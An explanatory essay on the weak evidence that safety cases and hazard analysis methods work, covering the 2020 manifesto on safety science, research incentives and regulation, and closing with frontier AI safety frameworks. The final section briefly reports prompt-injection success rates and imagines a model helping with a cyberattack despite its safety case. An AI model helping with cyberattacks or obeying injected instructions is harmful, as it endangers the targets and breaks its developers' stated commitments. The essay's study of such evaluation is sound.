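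Alexander adds that studies of real engineering work need both technical and social-science skills, and few engineers learn how to interview people or watch them work without influencing them. Rae and colleagues complain in their 2020 manifesto that safety researchers often accept people's descriptions of their own behaviour as a measure of what they do. They also object that safety researchers often use "case study" to mean an example they worked through themselves, while in other fields it means investigating something that would have happened anyway. These are the judgements of experienced researchers, and nobody has measured how many studies fail for lack of skill. The lack of skill should be one of the easier problems to fix, because an engineering department can work with a sociologist.

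### Why researchers prefer new methods

A doctoral student with three years to finish can invent a hazard analysis method, apply it to an imaginary machine and publish the result without anyone's permission. To test an existing method, the student must find a company and wait for a suitable project, and may then learn that the method makes no difference. Rae and colleagues point out that doctoral programmes often require a "novel contribution", and that examiners recognise a new method as novel more readily than a new observation or evaluation.

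They call the outcome a "methods lottery". They estimate that thousands of master's and doctoral theses have each presented a new method of hazard analysis. Industry will ignore nearly all of these methods, but a researcher whose method catches on can spend a whole career applying and refining it. *Manifesto for reality based safety science calls for industry action*, on the website of the safety software company myosh, reports a similar complaint from Rae about funding. Medical funders pay for thorough tests of treatments, Rae said, but safety research gets money only if it promises "shiny new pills".

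In one review, half of the studies discussed an approach that appeared in none of the others, as we would expect from such a lottery. This doesn't show that careers are the cause, because researchers might also abandon a method after finding that it doesn't work. But if they had tested their methods thoroughly enough to learn that, the reviews should have found more good evaluations.

Research on safety cases has followed a similar course. Habli and colleagues list two decades of work on notations, software tools, formal logic and ways of calculating confidence, and conclude that it has not produced a new theoretical understanding. Two researchers had already discussed automation and formal logic in detail in 1995. Provan and Rae discuss why this happens in the podcast *Are safety cases an impending crisis?* Rae had looked through some papers and doctoral theses and found that they took safety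 cases as given, then looked at how to improve them, automate them or extend them to new systems. None of this work examines whether safety cases should be written at all.

Rae used to belong to the York group that developed much of the modern method, and says on the podcast that the whole group depends on the existence of safety cases. This gives its members a reason not to look for bad news about safety cases, although three of them wrote the paper that calls the evidence weak. Rae respects all three and praises their scepticism, but wonders whether they will be able to carry out the research they propose, since engineers asked why they write safety cases might have to answer that York told them to.

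### When the law already requires the method

Companies have little reason to test a method that they have to use anyway. If an offshore operator pays for a study and learns that its safety cases have never changed a design, it still has to write them, and it has a document that would hurt its defence in court after an accident. If the study finds that the safety cases work, the operator carries on as before. The results would be more useful to a government deciding whether to keep the requirement, but a regulator that has enforced it for 30 years may not welcome a negative finding either.

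This explanation is based mostly on reasoning about incentives, but Rae and colleagues report a common complaint that fits it: "I would like to improve safety, but then I would be non-compliant." They also say that companies design safety management around legislation rather than evidence, and that regulators wait for researchers to tell them what to require.

On the podcast, Rae suggests that academics helped create this situation. They taught regulators that safety cases were the right way to demonstrate safety, regulators made companies write them, and academics then treated the companies' need for safety cases as a practical problem to solve. Companies' demand for help with safety cases is therefore poor evidence that the companies find them useful.

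Some regulators do ask questions that could have unwelcome answers. HSE paid for evaluations of its own offshore rules, California's regulator picked some workplaces for inspection at random, and two members of the Chemical Safety Board wanted more answers before they would recommend safety cases. But HSE's evaluations came after the rules had taken effect, when it was too late to set up a good comparison. The Board members asked before the decision was made, when a negative answer could still have changed it, but there was no time left to run a long study.

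### The 2020 manifesto

Rae and colleagues reject most of these explanations as excuses. They write that practitioners, regulators and researchers all blame one another for the lack of evidence, yet no organisation needs permission to collect data about its own work. Companies change their safety practices all the time and could record what happens. If they are wary of researchers, it is because researchers have tended to offer them expensive new tools rather than useful information about what they already do.

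Companies have good reason to keep the records these studies need, because records are easy to keep at the time and impossible to recreate later. But one company's records seldom include a comparison group, and a company that carefully documents its own failures takes a legal risk that its competitors avoid.

Rae and colleagues argue more broadly in the manifesto that safety science has stagnated. They borrow a test from the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who held that a healthy line of research keeps producing new predictions, some of which turn out to be true, while researchers in an unhealthy one spend their time explaining away its failures. Rae and colleagues think safety research usually goes wrong in the same way: researchers import a promising idea from another field, industry adopts it before anyone has tested it, and academics then publish elaborations of it for decades, eventually citing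 its popularity as evidence that it works.

Safety cases are one of the manifesto's three main examples. They were already in wide use when they were first mentioned in the journal *Safety Science* in 1996. Twenty years later, in a review in the same journal, Sujan and colleagues were still calling for research into whether safety cases were effective. The other two examples are safety climate questionnaires and STAMP, a theory of accidents that Leveson published in 2004. According to the manifesto, many papers have applied STAMP to particular accidents, but the theory itself has hardly changed.

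Lakatos designed the test for scientific theories. It applies awkwardly to a safety case, which is partly a legal duty and partly a tool, because a tool can be useful without predicting anything new. The simpler criticism, that researchers kept elaborating these methods without testing them, is easier to defend and doesn't depend on Lakatos's test.

Rae and colleagues describe the manifesto as personal opinion and reasoned argument. They make seven commitments and invite other researchers to do the same:

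1. Study work rather than accidents.
2. Describe how people work now before telling them to change.
3. Investigate and develop a theory before measuring anything.
4. Observe the practices under study directly.
5. Follow the standards of the discipline that a study draws on, such as psychology or economics.
6. Prefer case studies of real projects to worked examples.
7. Treat practitioners as respected partners.

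Researchers who kept these commitments wouldn't produce many trials soon. Rae and colleagues expect to spend the next few years mostly describing current practice, because they think nobody understands it well enough to know what to test. They also doubt that anyone can directly test a broad claim that some practice makes people safer. They would instead measure the steps by which it is supposed to do so, such as whether managers' behaviour changes what workers know. This is sensible because major accidents are so rare, but a regulator still wouldn't learn how many explosions safety cases prevent.

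The manifesto also demands a lot of the researchers it needs to persuade. It tells reviewers to cite the commitments when they reject papers, and predicts that the number of published papers will "decrease drastically" if researchers keep to them. A researcher who signed up alone would publish less than colleagues competing for the same jobs. Universities and funders would have to change what they reward, but the manifesto says much less to them than to researchers.

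Some later work follows the manifesto's advice. Habli and colleagues drew on it in their plans for testing safety cases, and the study of job cards directly observed a practice that many companies use but few people had examined. Osborne and colleagues compared the rules for safety engineering with what engineers do, which is close to the second commitment. However, Rae or Alexander co-wrote each of these three papers, and both also wrote the manifesto, so the papers don't show that other researchers have taken up its advice.

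The same two people also helped to write the 2010 classification, so much of the published criticism comes from a small group with links to York. This makes the reviews by Vilela, Martins and their colleagues more important, because these researchers are outside that group and also found weak evaluation.

### Does every precaution need a trial?

Some people would say the missing studies matter less than this suggests. Engineers can learn whether a fire wall protects the people behind it without a randomised trial, by heating a sample in a furnace, seeing how long it lasts and working out the rest from physics. Habli and colleagues accept that there are many good reasons to think safety cases might be a good idea, even without systematic experiments. They point to the debate over face coverings during the COVID-19 pandemic, in which Trisha Greenhalgh argued for a thoughtful interpretation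 of all the evidence.

Waiting for proof can also lead to deaths. Suppose 250 offshore installations each have a major accident once in 1,000 years on average, and safety cases would halve that rate. Together, the installations would average one accident every four years without safety cases and one every eight years with them. A government that waited ten years for better evidence would allow an average of 1.25 extra accidents, and the accident records from those ten years would almost certainly not settle whether safety cases work.

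This is a strong argument against demanding accident data before acting, but a much weaker one for never testing the method. A fire wall works through physics, which is the same on every platform, whereas a safety case works only if engineers notice something new and persuade a manager to spend money on it. Experience is also a poor guide, because an engineer can write safety cases for a whole career without seeing a major accident, and so may never learn whether they did any good.

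The comparison with face coverings fails because safety cases are expensive. A mask costs very little and people can stop wearing it at any time. A safety case can cost hundreds of thousands of pounds, and Habli and colleagues argue that the money is likely to come out of some other safety activity. If safety cases cut accidents on the 250 installations by 50%, but spending the same amount on inspections and equipment would have cut them by 60%, choosing safety cases would cause one extra accident every 40 years. That difference matters because a single accident can be as bad as Piper Alpha, and Britain has required offshore safety cases for more than 30 years.

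Research is worthwhile because nobody knows whether the alternative would have been better or worse. Habli and colleagues warn that a lack of evidence can also hold back good ideas, because companies have no reason to adopt an improvement that nobody has shown to work. A regulator can act and gather evidence at the same time. Rae and colleagues suggest that where there is no evidence, practitioners should proceed cautiously and help researchers collect some. It would be reasonable to ask for more evidence when a method is expensive, compulsory and hard to abandon, as safety cases often are.

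### The same gap in AI

AI developers have recently begun to borrow these methods. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue that safety cases could help developers of the most advanced AI systems, and the governments that regulate them, decide whether a system is safe enough. An online forum post, *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, quotes Buhl and colleagues as saying that there is "little empirical evidence" that safety cases work and that such evidence is hard to produce, but that most practitioners consider safety cases effective. The method is therefore spreading to another industry largely because of its reputation in older ones, much as Rae and colleagues would have predicted.

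By November 2025, at least 12 AI companies had published or announced frameworks for managing the risks of their most capable models, and several leading developers referred to safety cases in theirs. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) looked at how well such measures work and cites an OECD analysis of 20 organisations that had reported on how they manage AI risks. Few of the 20 disclosed their full methods or systematically checked whether their documented controls matched what happened in practice.

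The 20 organisations volunteered to report, so they may well be more careful than average. An organisation could also have made such checks without mentioning them. The finding covers more than the companies with the most powerful models. OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, a summary of the results, describes a group ranging from multinationals to small advisory firms and universities. Participants strongly opposed any ranking of the reports, because it could penalise honesty and discourage others from taking part. Several said that writing their report clarified who was responsible for what and improved communication between teams. Supporters of safety cases describe similar benefits, and in both cases the evidence is mostly the writers' own accounts of their work.

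Bengio and colleagues also cite research showing that even leading companies with formal frameworks often have no system for connecting incidents to their safety documents. This is a missed opportunity, because AI products have far more users than oil platforms and fail much more often. Suppose a company's safety case claims that its model will refuse to help with cyberattacks, and the model helps with one. If the company recorded which claim had failed and why, it would soon learn which of its arguments to trust. Without that record, it may fix the software but leave the safety case unchanged.

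AI developers and outside researchers do regularly test technical safeguards by attacking models. In one kind of attack, someone hides instructions in the material a model reads. According to developers' figures for models released up to July 2025, these attacks succeeded about half the time when attackers had ten tries, and the success rate had been falling. Researchers can get such figures quickly because an attack takes few resources and either works or doesn't. It is much harder to find out whether a risk framework has ever led a company to delay a release it would otherwise have gone ahead with.

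The pace of the AI industry adds a problem that offshore engineers don't have. Bengio and colleagues attribute part of the shortage of evidence to how quickly developers build and release models, which leaves little time to study safeguards under realistic conditions. A five-year study of the kind that Habli and colleagues sketched for aircraft software would outlast several generations of AI models. Bengio and colleagues also note that most government and international frameworks for AI dated from 2025, too recently to judge their effects. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published that February, still described the evidence on how well AI risk management works in practice as "limited", and added that a lack of common standards made it harder to assess. AI companies can fairly say that their methods are new, but Britain's nuclear industry has had to write safety cases since 1965.
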